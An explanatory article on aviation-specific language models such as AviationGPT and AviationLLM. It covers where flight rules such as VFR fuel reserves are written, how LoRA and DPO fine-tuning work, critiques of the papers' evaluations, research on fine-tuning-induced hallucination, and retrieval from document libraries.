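# Aviation language models and the risk of hallucinated answers about rules and procedures

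## Aviation rules, aircraft handbooks and the language models asked about them

A language model is a computer program trained to predict the next piece of a text, and it answers questions by generating text. Developers adapt language models to aviation by training them further on aviation material, giving them aviation documents to answer from, or both. Examples include AviationGPT, from the American research organisation MITRE, and AviationLLM, from Wuhan University and a China Eastern Airlines technology company. Pilots can also ask general-purpose models the same questions, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Both kinds of model can state a false rule or emergency step as fluently as a true one, an error that researchers call a hallucination.

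Judging whether an answer is false requires some knowledge of where aviation's rules are written. They are spread across many texts that differ in author and legal force, and a statement that is true for one aircraft or country can be false for another.

### The documents and their force

In the United States, the binding flight rules are in Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations (14 CFR). Pilots call them the FARs. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the national regulator, writes them, usually after publishing a proposal and taking public comments. A pilot who breaks one can face action against their certificate.

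The FAA also publishes the Aeronautical Information Manual (AIM), which explains ordinary practice for pilots and air traffic controllers, including how to join the traffic around an airport, what a controller's phrases mean, and what to do when the radio fails. The FAA's *Flight Information Publication Policy* (2015) describes the manual as "not regulatory". Similarly, advisory circulars, which explain acceptable ways of meeting a rule, do not bind the public unless a regulation incorporates them by reference, according to the FAA's *Code of Federal Regulations and Advisory Circulars*.

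Calling the Aeronautical Information Manual (AIM) "advisory" can suggest that pilots have more freedom than they do. AVweb's *AIM Is Non-Regulatory*, first published in 2019 and written by the flight instructor and aviation lawyer Mark Kolber, reviews the case law. The FAA charges pilots with violating regulations, never the AIM, but judges often use the AIM to determine what a regulation required. In a 1992 case, a pilot with an instrument clearance and an instruction to "hold for release" took off under visual rules, then argued that the phrase meant there was no clearance to violate. The National Transportation Safety Board ruled against the pilot because of the AIM's wording. FAA guidance can also help pilots. In 2004, one defeated a charge of flying an unairworthy aircraft, largely because the inspector had ignored the FAA's own circular on cracked tyres.

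Some AIM material also restates binding law. The manual's pages on airport traffic patterns repeatedly use the word "recommended", but the left-hand turns they describe come from 14 CFR 91.126 and 91.127. A model that answered "the AIM is advisory, so left turns are optional" would be drawing a false conclusion from a true premise.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which has 193 member states, maintains more than 12,000 international standards and recommended practices, most of them in the 19 Annexes to the Chicago Convention of 1944. An Annex binds pilots only once a state writes its contents into its own law, and ICAO treats interpretation and implementation as each state's sovereign responsibility. Under Article 38 of the convention, a state whose rules depart from a standard must notify ICAO immediately. ICAO only urges states to report departures from recommended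 practices, according to its *Formulation and Implementation of Standards and Recommended Practices*.

The FAA's *GEN 1.7 Differences From ICAO Standards, Recommended Practices and Procedures* lists many differences between US and international rules. For example, the United States issues no multi-crew pilot licence, does not use the term "danger area", and applies its pilot age limit of 65 to airline operations under part 121 but to no other commercial air transport. An answer taken from an ICAO Annex can therefore state the international standard correctly but be wrong for a flight in the United States.

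The procedure for restarting a particular engine is in the Pilot's Operating Handbook (POH), not in any of these texts. The manufacturer writes the POH and the FAA approves it, according to CFI Notebook's *Publications & References*. It contains the limits, performance figures and emergency procedures for one aircraft type. A glide speed that is correct for one type may be dangerous in another. Airline crews also use company manuals, which can set tighter limits than the law. Airlines rarely publish these manuals, so they are unlikely to be in a model's training data.

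The texts also go out of date at different rates. The FAA's *Aeronautical Information Manual (AIM)* gets a new edition or revision roughly every six months, and the next full edition is due on 24 December 2026. ASA, which publishes printed copies of the regulations, warns readers that they can change on any day. Notices called NOTAMs go out of date fastest. FAA policy requires one for any time-critical change to published data that takes effect before the agency can republish the data, such as a radio beacon going out of service.

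### One fuel rule and its variants

The correct answer to a question about fuel reserves depends on the type of aircraft and the time of day. Under visual flight rules (VFR), a pilot navigates and avoids other aircraft mainly by looking out of the window, in weather good enough to do so. Before a VFR flight, the pilot must load enough fuel to reach the destination, plus a reserve. The eCFR's *§ 91.151 Fuel requirements for flight in VFR conditions*, as it stood on 13 August 2026, sets the reserve for an aeroplane at 30 minutes of flying by day and 45 at night, both at normal cruising speed. For a rotorcraft, the class that includes helicopters, it is 20 minutes at any hour. An aeroplane that burns eight gallons an hour therefore needs a reserve of four gallons by day and six at night.

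The rule forbids a pilot to "begin a flight" without that fuel, taking wind and forecast weather into account. A pilot who meets an unexpected headwind and lands with 20 minutes of fuel left has not broken it by that fact alone. A separate rule, in the eCFR's *§ 91.167 Fuel requirements for flight in IFR conditions*, covers flight by instruments (IFR). The pilots' association AOPA summarises it as requiring enough fuel to reach the destination, then an alternate airport, and then fly for another 45 minutes, or 30 in a helicopter. So "45 minutes" is the wrong answer for an aeroplane on a daytime visual flight, though it would be right for a visual flight at night or a flight by instruments. A pilot who wrongly loads 45 minutes by day carries some extra weight, while one who wrongly loads 30 at night has a third less reserve than the rule requires.

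Other countries' figures look almost the same:

| Visual flight, minutes of reserve | Aeroplane, day | Aeroplane, night | Helicopter | Speed assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 14 CFR 91.151 | 30 | 45 | 20 | Normal cruise |
| Canada, general rule | 30 | 45 | 20 | Normal cruise |
| UK and EU, private flights | 30, or 10 for a local flight in sight of the field | 45 | 20, or 10 for some specialised flights by day | Mostly holding speed for aeroplanes, best-range speed for helicopters |

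The Canadian and American rules are worded differently. The general rule in the Government of Canada's *Canadian Aviation Regulations* applies at departure and again whenever the pilot changes the destination in flight. It also requires fuel for taxiing, weather and foreseeable traffic delays. The required reserve is 20 minutes for helicopters and 30 for other aircraft, so a gyroplane, which American law counts as a rotorcraft, needs 20 minutes in the United States and 30 in Canada. For airlines, section 705.25 of the same regulations (2025) sets 45 minutes for visual flight, day or night.

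Britain is the hardest case because the figures stayed the same while their legal status changed. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *NCO.OP.125* (2024), the binding rule for private flights, gives no number of minutes. It requires the pilot to plan a final reserve after considering how dangerous a forced landing would be and how likely it is that something unexpected will use extra fuel. The familiar figures are in the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *AMC1 NCO.OP.125(b) Fuel or energy and oil supply*. AMC stands for "acceptable means of compliance", the regulator's published way of satisfying a rule. The European Union figures, in EASA's *AMC and GM to Part-NCO* (2022), are identical. The older British helicopter rule, the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *NCO.OP.126 Fuel and oil supply*, had the 20-minute figure in the binding text. The new fuel-planning rules took effect on 30 October 2025,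 according to the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Revised Applicability Date of Changes to UK Regulation (EU) No. 965/2012*, and even then the authority gave operators extra time to adapt their training. The statement "British law requires a helicopter to carry 20 minutes' reserve on a visual flight" was therefore accurate in the summer of 2025. It is now strictly incorrect, although a pilot who relied on it would still load a sensible amount of fuel.

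### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around it picks one, usually among the most likely, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. This process does not by itself include checking the regulations in 14 CFR. Suppose the text so far is "By day, an aeroplane flying under VFR needs a fuel reserve of". The token "30" will probably score high, because many web pages and textbooks continue that way. "45" and "20" will also get some probability, because they appear in similar sentences.

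The model computes the probabilities using its weights, which are numbers, often many billions of them, that determine how it turns input into output. Training adjusts those weights over an enormous body of text so that the token that really comes next becomes more probable. Fine-tuning is a further, much smaller round of training that fits an existing model to a particular field or task. In retrieval, a search program finds passages relevant to the question and gives them to the model along with the question, and the model answers from them with its weights unchanged.

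A model's unaided knowledge is better where its training text was plentiful and consistent. Brooker and Hughes (2026), in *Pre-Flight*, a multiple-choice test of aviation knowledge, found that models did worse on American regulatory detail than on ICAO material. They suggest that much of the ICAO material is in training data because the industry publishes international documents openly. This can be only part of the explanation, since the American regulations (14 CFR) are also free online.

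Without retrieval, a language model also lacks anything regulators publish after its training text ends. A model whose training text ended in mid-2025 would contain the old British helicopter rule but nothing about the rules in force since October. It would lack any later amendments to 14 CFR and every current NOTAM. Retrieval can supply the missing material if someone has loaded the current document and the search finds it.

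### Who asks, and for what

Research on such systems is recent. *Enhancing aviation safety with artificial intelligence* (Yiu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 175 studies. The first of these to use a language model, from 2022, described a question-answering system for aviation safety. By 2024, language models accounted for 28.3% of the year's 46 publications.

Commercial products show the expected users more clearly. PilotGPT, a subscription app, costs $49.99 a month, with a lower price for student pilots, instructors and people training for the airlines, and special terms for flight schools. The company lists the user's own POH, 14 CFR, the AIM and live NOTAMs among its sources. It admits that language models can confidently give wrong numbers and can produce procedures that do not match the rule, and it offers retrieval as the remedy. This is the vendor's own account, which indicates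 its target customers but not how many pilots ask language models such questions. Airline crews and dispatchers are also possible users. Dispatchers are ground staff who plan airline flights and, in the United States, share legal responsibility for them with the captain.

People may ask about the night fuel reserve for study, for planning on the ground or for advice in flight. A student asks what the reserve is while preparing for an examination, or an instructor asks for a lesson on it. A pilot or dispatcher asks while planning how much fuel an aircraft needs that night. A pilot in flight asks because the gauges are lower than expected, when the legal minimum for departure is no longer useful. EASA's guidance is that a pilot whose fuel falls below the final reserve should treat the situation as an emergency.

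A use is safety-critical if an error can contribute directly to an accident. Advice during flight is safety-critical, regardless of what approval regulators may require for the software, because the pilot may act on the answer within seconds and have no time to check it. Planning is safety-critical when the answer determines something the flight depends on, such as fuel or loading, but asking which form to file is not.

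People disagree about whether using a language model for study is safety critical. Brooker and Hughes confine their benchmark to "non safety critical business operations", and they list generating training material among the business uses that companies propose for language models. There is a fair case for treating study as non safety critical too, because a student's wrong answer has to get past an instructor, an examiner and the planning of an actual flight before it can hurt anyone. PilotGPT is harder to classify, since the company sells one app for all three purposes and describes a pilot 1,200 feet above the ground, racing a gust front to the runway.

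One argument against a firm boundary between study and in-flight use is that people remember what they study. A student might ask a model about fuel reserves, read "30 minutes" with no mention of the longer reserve required at night, and pass an examination that doesn't test the difference. A year later the student, now licensed, leaves after dark with 30 minutes in reserve. A log of in-flight queries would not show the mistake, because the pilot didn't consult a model that evening. The pilot could have looked up 91.151 in under a minute but, being sure of the number, had little reason to.

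## Training a model on aviation material: AviationGPT and AviationLLM

Aviation material makes up only a small part of a general-purpose model's training text. A developer who wants a model to give the right night fuel reserve without a document to consult has to train it further. There are three common ways to do this, and they need different data.

### Three kinds of further training

Continued pretraining repeats the original next-word exercise on unlabelled text from one field. The model assigns a text the probability

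$$p(w) = \prod_{t} p(w_t \mid w_{<t}),$$

which is the probability of each token given those before it, multiplied together. Training raises that product. If the text is 14 CFR 91.151, "45" becomes more probable after words about flying at night. Nobody has to write questions or mark answers, so a developer can feed in whole manuals. *StatLLaMA* (2026), which adapts a model to statistics, describes the method as building a "knowledge foundation" that later fine-tuning puts to use.

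It is unsettled how much continued pretraining a model needs. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) reports that the developers of the medical model MedGemma did no text-based continued pretraining, while those of the science model Intern-S1 used five trillion tokens. It also reports that teaching a specific set of new facts this way is difficult. The main risk is that the model loses general abilities it had before. Developers often mix in some general text to prevent this, as *Beyond Static Models* (2026) describes.

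Instruction tuning trains a model on pairs of questions and desired answers, which someone has to write or extract from existing pages. For example, "What reserve does an aeroplane need for a VFR flight at night?" might be paired with "45 minutes at normal cruising speed". The model learns to answer a question instead of continuing it, and it learns how long and detailed an answer should be and how confident to sound. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, call instruction tuning a poor way to add knowledge, because a model needs to see a fact many times to learn it reliably and this stage of training is comparatively small. They recommend adding knowledge through continued pretraining or retrieval.

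Preference training needs two answers to the same question and a judgment of which is better. It suits cases where the model can already produce the good answer but does not do so often enough. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half the population believes. A model should be able to recognise the misconception without asserting it half the time. Similarly, a model that sometimes answers 30 minutes and sometimes 45 for a night flight could learn to answer 45 consistently.

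Some aviation researchers have adapted smaller models that analyse text but do not hold conversations. In *Aviation-BERT*, Chandra, Jing and colleagues (2023) trained Google's BERT further on accident and incident narratives, and it outperformed the original at mining aviation texts. In NASA's *Towards an Aviation Large Language Model by Fine-tuning and Evaluating Transformers*, Nielsen, Clarke and Kalyanam (2024) trained RoBERTa, a similar model, on FAA documents about airspace procedures and raised its accuracy by 4–6% on two classification tasks.

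### AviationGPT

Wang, Chou and colleagues (2023) built MITRE's *AviationGPT* by applying continued pretraining and instruction tuning to two families of openly available models, Meta's LLaMA-2 (7, 13 and 70 billion weights) and Mistral (7 billion weights). For continued pretraining they collected 52 aviation books from NASA and FAA websites, about 750 MITRE technical reports, about 1,400 documents planning MITRE's research for its sponsors, and introductions to databases such as NOTAMs and airport weather reports. They do not list the 52 titles, and they name neither 14 CFR nor any aircraft handbook. Much of the material concerns air traffic management and would not help answer a pilot's question about a fuel rule.

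The instruction set has about 150,000 records. They come from nearly 20 FAA websites, from glossaries, and from examples that MITRE staff labelled by hand in earlier projects. In one record, the task is to decode the weather abbreviation "SH", and the answer is "Shower". Another explains the tracking number that the FAA assigns to each pilot.

Each of the two stages ran for one epoch, a single pass through its data. For the 70-billion-weight model, continued pretraining took about 48 hours on four graphics processors and instruction tuning about an hour and a half. The team limited the time and hardware needed by storing the original weights in a compressed 4-bit form, leaving them fixed, and training only a small addition to them. This addition uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) at Microsoft introduced in *LoRA*.

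A language model consists largely of matrices, which are rectangular tables of weights. In ordinary fine-tuning, every number in a matrix $W_0$ can change. LoRA freezes $W_0$ and adds the product of two much thinner matrices, $B$ and $A$, so that an input $x$ produces

$$h = W_0x + \frac{\alpha}{r}BAx.$$

Here $r$ is the rank, the width of the thin matrices, and $\alpha$ is a constant that scales the addition. $B$ starts as all zeros, so the product $BA$ is zero and the model initially behaves as it did before. Training adjusts only $A$ and $B$. Afterwards the developer can add the scaled product into $W_0$, so the model runs as fast as the original.

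AviationGPT applies LoRA with rank 8 to four matrices in each layer's attention mechanism, which relates each token to earlier ones. In LLaMA-2-7B, each of these matrices is 4096 by 4096 and holds about 16.8 million weights. LoRA instead trains a pair of thin matrices that together hold 8 × 4096 + 4096 × 8 = 65,536 weights. With four such pairs in each of the 32 layers, or 128 in all, LoRA trains about 8.4 million weights, roughly 0.12% of the model's size.

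Such a small share can be enough for some purposes. Hu and colleagues proposed that the weight changes needed to adapt a model to a task have a low rank, and they found that a rank of one or two could suffice even for GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights. But in their tasks, such as summarising conversations and turning questions into database queries, the input contains most of the information. They did not examine whether an adapter this small could hold the contents of a rule book.

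#### The runway test

The AviationGPT paper gives an overall score for only one test, which used digital ATIS messages, the short bulletins in which busy airports announce their weather, runways in use and closures. The model had to extract the arrival and departure runways from 100 randomly chosen messages. MITRE's existing program for this task, built from thousands of lines of hand-written rules, found the arrival runways correctly in 39% of messages and the departure runways in 50%. The aviation version of Mistral scored 94% and 96%.

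The gaps of 55 and 46 percentage points are large enough that the small sample is not a major concern. But the program used for comparison, which relied on hand-written rules, was easy to beat. For example, it found no runway in a message from the published sample that contains the words "LAND RY 31" and "DEPART RY 31".

This result is useful to anyone processing airport messages, but it doesn't test question answering. The right runway is always in the message, so a model can find it without knowing any aviation rule. A high score doesn't show whether the same model would answer 30 or 45 minutes when asked about the fuel reserve required at night. The paper's other demonstrations, such as building a timeline from a traffic-management log, are single examples without a score. Wang and colleagues also write that the model gives accurate responses within the aviation domain, but they report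 no accuracy figure for questions about aviation.

They did not run the original Mistral on the 100 messages either. Their prompt included instructions and several solved examples, which are often enough for a general-purpose model to do an extraction task, so the aviation training may have contributed most of the 94% or almost none of it. The Aviation-BERT and NASA RoBERTa teams both compared their adapted model with the original, so this comparison had precedent in the field.

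#### Whether the training changed much

AviationGPT's learning rate is a reason to suspect that the contribution was small. The learning rate determines how far each training step moves the weights, and Wang and colleagues set it to $10^{-6}$ in both stages. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) reports that LoRA typically needs rates 10 to 100 times higher than full fine-tuning does. In that study's language tests, LoRA averaged 55.23 points at the lowest rate tried and 79.66 at $10^{-4}$. The effect was larger in CLIP, a model that matches images to text. *Matched-Learning-Rate Analysis of Attention Drift and Transfer Retention in Fine-Tuned CLIP* (2026) reports that LoRA reached a mean accuracy of only 19.13% at AviationGPT's rate, but 91.91% on a set of pet photographs at $5\times10^{-5}$.

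*Reasoning Supervision and Capability Retention in LoRA Domain Adaptation* (2026) offers a closer comparison. It trained the language model Qwen3-8B for one epoch under many settings and kept only the runs that beat the original model on every task, both in the new field and outside it. Since $\alpha$ and $r$ also affect the size of a step, the study compares runs by the learning rate multiplied by $\alpha/r$. Three of the five best runs had a value of $1.25\times10^{-5}$, and the other two had twice that. AviationGPT, with $\alpha$ at 16 and $r$ at 8, had a value of $2\times10^{-6}$, about a sixth of the smaller figure. The models and data differ, so this does not prove that AviationGPT was undertrained, but it makes it plausible that the finished model was not very different from the one MITRE downloaded.

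LoRA itself does not cause this. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret* summarises 2025 experiments at Thinking Machines Lab in which correctly configured LoRA matched full fine-tuning with about two thirds of the computation.

The LLaMA-2 versions of AviationGPT started from Meta's chat models, which had already been through instruction tuning. Plain next-word training can damage such a model. In *IKnow* (2025), continued pretraining of all the weights lowered a small Llama chat model's score on one question-answering test from 34.71 to 0.2 but hardly changed its score on another. With LoRA, the first score rose to 37.19 instead. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026) describes a different remedy used by developers of clinical models, who blend the weights from continued pretraining with those of the original chat model. They then divide the new model's accuracy by the original's,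 so a result below one shows a loss. Wang and colleagues followed continued pretraining with their own instruction tuning, which may have repaired any damage, but we can't tell whether it did without the original chat model's score.

MITRE has since worked on measurement as well. With the FAA, MITRE (2025) released ALUE, a public benchmark for language models on aerospace tasks.

### How direct preference optimization works

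AviationLLM's developers trained it with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method devised by Rafailov and colleagues. Earlier preference training methods trained a separate reward model to score answers, then used reinforcement learning to steer the language model towards high scores. DPO uses algebra to eliminate the separate reward model.

Suppose that every answer $y$ to a question $x$ has a reward $r(x,y)$, a number for how good it is. Call the preferred answer $y_w$ and the rejected one $y_l$. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of relating scores to choices, puts the probability that a judge prefers $y_w$ at

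$$\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If the two rewards are equal, the probability is one half. It approaches one as the preferred answer pulls ahead.

The aim is a model $\pi$ that earns high rewards without straying far from a fixed starting model, the reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. A constant $\beta$ sets the price of straying. This problem has an exact solution, in which the best model takes the reference's probability for each answer and multiplies it by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales so that all the probabilities add up to one. Solving that for the reward gives

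$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The rescaling term $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, which no computer could carry out in practice. But it depends only on the question. Both answers in a pair share it, so it disappears when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains is a loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, containing nothing but probabilities that the two models can supply:

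$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(\rho_w-\rho_l)\big).$$

Here $\rho_w$ is the log-ratio of the preferred answer's probability under the model being trained to its probability under the reference model, and $\rho_l$ is the same quantity for the rejected answer.

At the start of training, the model and the reference are identical, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, about 0.69. Later, the log-ratio of the preferred answer might be +2, meaning that the model is about 7.4 times as likely as the reference to produce it. The log-ratio of the rejected answer might be −1, meaning that its probability has fallen to about 37% of what it was. With $\beta$ = 0.1, the margin is then 0.1 × (2 − (−1)) = 0.3, and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0.3)$, about 0.55.

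Log-ratios of −1 and −4 would give the same margin and the same loss of 0.55, but the preferred answer would be less probable than it was before training, and the rejected answer's probability would have fallen further. DPO rewards the gap between the two answers, so it does not guarantee that the better one becomes more likely. This matters if the better answer contains a fuel figure that a pilot will rely on.

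Each training step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. A shared factor, $\sigma$ of minus the margin, scales both changes. It is 0.5 at the start and about 0.43 in the example, and it shrinks towards zero once the model separates the pair clearly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this factor could make a model degenerate. The AviationLLM paper prints a different formula, its equation 7, which multiplies each change by that answer's own probability ratio. In the example, this would weight the preferred answer by 7.4 and the rejected one by 0.37, and the preferred answer's weight would keep growing as the model came to favour it. But the loss printed just above equation 7 is the standard one, and training software normally derives the step from the loss, so the error probably didn't affect the model.

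### AviationLLM: facts or style

In *AviationLLM*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2025) describe a system for teaching aviation theory, a field where they saw a shortage of instructors and too many inaccurate answers online. They started from Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Under expert guidance, annotators turned textbooks, academic literature and documents from ICAO and national authorities into 9,740 question-and-answer pairs on subjects such as aerodynamics, meteorology, visual flight rules and civil aviation regulations. The answers in these pairs served as the preferred answers in training.

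For the rejected answers, the team put the same questions to what they call "untrained" language models, presumably meaning models without aviation training, since a network with no training at all would produce gibberish. They treated the annotated answer in each pair as the better one because of its source. They describe the rejected answers as "coarse-grained" but mention no check that each one was worse.

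This makes it doubtful that the training teaches much about aviation. For example, the annotated answer on night fuel might cite the regulation, give 45 minutes at normal cruising speed and explain the daytime figure too, while the general model's answer reads "you should have about 45 minutes of fuel left". Both answers have the right number, so DPO would push the model towards citations, precision and an expert's phrasing, and would make a plain but correct sentence less likely. A pair designed to teach the fact would use identical wording, with 45 in the preferred answer and 30 in the rejected one.

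Wan and colleagues preferred DPO because, they argue, instruction tuning data cover too little of the subject, which can lead to plausible but false answers. But DPO learned from the same 9,740 expert answers, and the rejected answers add no reliable aviation knowledge, so the coverage was no wider. They also credit the reference model with limiting hallucination. The reference model does keep the trained model close to Qwen, including where Qwen is wrong.

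However, DPO normally raises the probability of the whole preferred answer, including any facts in it. Where the general model was wrong, the pair contrasts a true statement with a false one, and the trained model may learn some of the difference. How often this happened depends on how many of the 9,740 rejected answers contained errors, which the team could have counted but did not report.

The training also departs from the usual procedure, in which the reference model generates both answers so that the model learns to choose between things it might have written. Where that is not possible, Rafailov and colleagues advise first fine-tuning the reference model on the preferred answers, but Wan and colleagues describe no such step. They also omit the value of $\beta$ and the number of epochs.

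#### Results

The first comparison was between the DPO model and a copy of Qwen instruction-tuned on the same data. An AI judge, Alibaba's Themis-turbo, compared their answers to 500 questions on six criteria, including accuracy, clarity of structure and timeliness. The DPO model won 285 times, lost 192 and tied 23, a lead that is very unlikely to be luck. The paper claims that the DPO model was better on all six criteria but publishes only the overall count. A judge of this kind could also be responding to structure and completeness more than to truth.

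The paper gives the instruction-tuned model's share of wins as 0.43, but 192 of 500 is 38%. The 0.43 is what remains after subtracting DPO's 57%, so it wrongly counts every tie as a win for the instruction-tuned model. DPO's lead is about 19 points, not the 14 the paper reports.

Human experts then scored 100 answers from each of four variants, on a scale from 0 to 5. Two of these variants could also retrieve passages from a library of aviation documents:

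| Variant | Fluency | Accuracy | Timeliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | 2.98 | 4.38 | 3.56 |
| DPO | 3.43 | 4.43 | 3.75 |
| Instruction tuning with retrieval | 3.98 | 4.56 | 4.42 |
| DPO with retrieval | 4.25 | 4.83 | 4.63 |

Without retrieval, DPO improved fluency by 0.45 points and accuracy by 0.05, roughly what one would expect if the training had mostly taught style. With retrieval, it improved both by 0.27. DPO may have made the model better at using the retrieved passages, but the larger gain in accuracy might also be partly noise, since there were 100 answers per variant and no published spread of scores.

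Even an average as high as 4.83 can hide the errors that matter most in aviation. If each answer received a single score, 100 answers would average 4.83 with 83 fives and 17 fours, or with 96 fives, one three and three zeros. The first set would serve a student well, but the second could include three false emergency procedures.

The 500 test questions came from a random sample of the dataset that supplied the training pairs, and the team does not say that it held any of them out of training. If some were also in the training data, they would inflate the accuracy scores, because the models could reproduce answers they were trained on. Both models would have had this advantage, so it does not by itself explain DPO's lead.

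The team also did not test the original Qwen2.5-14B, without any aviation training. DPO beat instruction tuning, but it is unclear whether either improved on the original model. Research on fine-tuning suggests that both could have made it worse, even though the training answers came from experts.

### How learning new facts can cause hallucinations

The best-known experiment on this is *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* by Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024). They first tested which facts a Google model, PaLM 2-S, had already learned. They asked the model each question, such as where a certain town is, with ten different sets of worked examples, and collected 17 answers for each set. If none of the 170 answers was right, they classed the fact as unknown. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested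 it on other questions.

The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Learning them made it hallucinate more on other questions, even though all the training answers were true. When half the training facts were unknown, test accuracy was 43.0% if the researchers stopped training at the best point, usually after five to ten epochs, and 38.8% after 50 epochs. Training on unknown facts alone did more harm. Accuracy on test facts that the model had reliably given before fine-tuning fell from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8% at the end.

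Stopping training early avoided most of the damage, as did removing the unknown facts or relabelling them "I don't know". The study was limited to one model and very short answers, and it left DPO to future work.

Later research has confirmed the effect in other models and partly explained it. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced it in two sizes of Qwen2.5 and in Llama 3.1. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion weights, learned the format of the task in the first epoch or two, and its accuracy on facts it already knew that were not in the training set peaked at 93%. Accuracy then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the new facts. When the training set contained only known facts, accuracy stayed near 96%. In the larger models, accuracy fell by 11 to 12 points, but by 18 to 19 points on facts that a model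 had given only some of the time.

To find the cause, the team invented places and taught the model which countries they were in. Some had names assembled from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had random codes for names. After a million invented facts, accuracy on real places had dropped by 39 points with the realistic names and by no more than 4 with the codes. If the model had run out of capacity or learned to guess, accuracy should have suffered in both cases. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that a new fact disturbs stored facts in proportion to how similar the model's internal representations of their subjects are. For example, learning that Bergadena is in Greece also makes the model more likely to place Milan there.

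None of these studies tested flight rules, but rules seem prone to this kind of interference. The American fuel reserves for day and night are in the same regulation and share most of their wording. The Canadian rule matches the American one for aeroplanes but differs for gyroplanes. Handbooks for successive variants of one aircraft can differ in a single speed. Repeatedly training a model on one of these figures could plausibly change its answer about a similar one.

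Training on material that is entirely new to a model can also make it less accurate on facts it already knew. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, using invented biographies with four kinds of fact, such as a person's university or year of birth. When all the training examples of one kind were new, accuracy on known facts of that kind fell by more than half, and accuracy on other questions fell too. Even a small amount of new material, which might include an airline's private fuel policy, markedly reduced accuracy if the model saw no familiar examples of the same kind. Dang and colleagues found that they could remedy this by adding just a few known facts near the end of training.

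Kaplan and colleagues penalise the model during training whenever its predictions drift from those of an earlier copy of itself. This cut the drop in accuracy on known facts from about 15 points to 2, while the model still learned nearly all the new facts. LoRA gave much less protection. Final accuracy on the known facts was 78.0% with ordinary fine-tuning, 81.4% with LoRA at rank 16, 83.4% with LoRA at rank 64 and about 91% with the penalty.

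These experiments repeat unfamiliar facts over many epochs, which exaggerates what happens in ordinary instruction tuning. When Kaplan and colleagues used a general-purpose instruction set instead, factual accuracy on a 229-question test rose from 82.0% to 86.9% by the third epoch, then fell to 79.5% by the fifth, a net loss of 2.5 points.

AviationGPT probably escaped most of this harm because its training was unlikely to teach it many new facts. A single epoch at a very low learning rate is enough to learn a format, but probably not many facts. The matrices it trained were also all in the attention mechanism. Kaplan and colleagues found that the 1.5-billion-weight model learned 1% of the new facts when they trained only its attention matrices, and 95% when they trained everything. In larger models, however, they report that attention training taught enough new facts to cause forgetting.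 The harm to AviationLLM is harder to judge because its learning rate was 300 times AviationGPT's, its number of epochs is unknown, and the experiments on forgetting used supervised fine-tuning rather than DPO.

Becker and colleagues instead remove from the training answers every claim the model cannot already recall. They tested this on Qwen3-4B with 3,468 general-purpose examples, in which about a fifth of the factual claims failed the recall test. When they asked the model for 500 short biographies, the share of claims supported by evidence rose from 36.0% to 56.2%. But the model declined 252 of the requests, compared with 4 after ordinary tuning, and the number of supported claims fell by about half.

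Applied to aviation, that method would make a model better at admitting what it doesn't know, but it wouldn't teach the model any new rules. The rules also keep changing. In October 2025, Britain moved its 20-minute helicopter reserve out of binding law. To put that change in a model's weights, a developer would have had to train the model on a statement worded almost identically to the old one. Wan and colleagues avoid this by making updates in their document library, where they can replace a file without any training.

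## Answering from retrieved aviation documents

Keeping the rules in a document library makes them easier to update, but the model then depends on a search program to find the right passage for each question. The model can still answer wrongly when the correct rule is in the library, because the search may miss the passage or the model may misuse it.

### From question to answer

Besides training AviationGPT, Wang and colleagues gave it a collection of documents to search. They cut the documents into chunks of 500 tokens, about 375 English words. A smaller model called an encoder then turned each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that represents what the chunk is about. Encoders learn to give texts on similar subjects similar vectors, even when the texts share few words. A database stores each vector with its chunk.

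When a user asks a question, the same encoder turns the question into a vector $q$. The search program compares it with the vector $d$ of each chunk, usually by cosine similarity, which Wan and colleagues also use in AviationLLM:

$$\cos(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}.$$

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching numbers. The fraction divides this sum by the product of the vectors' lengths, so only their directions affect the result. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

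Real vectors have hundreds of numbers or more, but three are enough for an example. Suppose they stood for fuel, night flying and use of the radio. A question about the fuel reserve at night might have the vector (3, 4, 0), whose length is $\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=5$. Three invented chunk vectors, each also of length 5, would score as follows:

| Chunk | Vector | Calculation | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
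| Fuel reserves by day and night | (4, 3, 0) | (12 + 12 + 0) ÷ 25 | 0.96 |
| Switching on runway lights by radio at night | (0, 4, 3) | (0 + 16 + 0) ÷ 25 | 0.64 |
| What to do if the radio fails | (0, 0, 5) | (0 + 0 + 0) ÷ 25 | 0 |

The program adds the highest-scoring chunks, often five or ten, to the prompt (the text the model receives), along with the question and an instruction to answer from those chunks. The model then predicts one token after another as usual. A passage on night fuel reserves makes "45" much more probable, but the model can still produce a different number.

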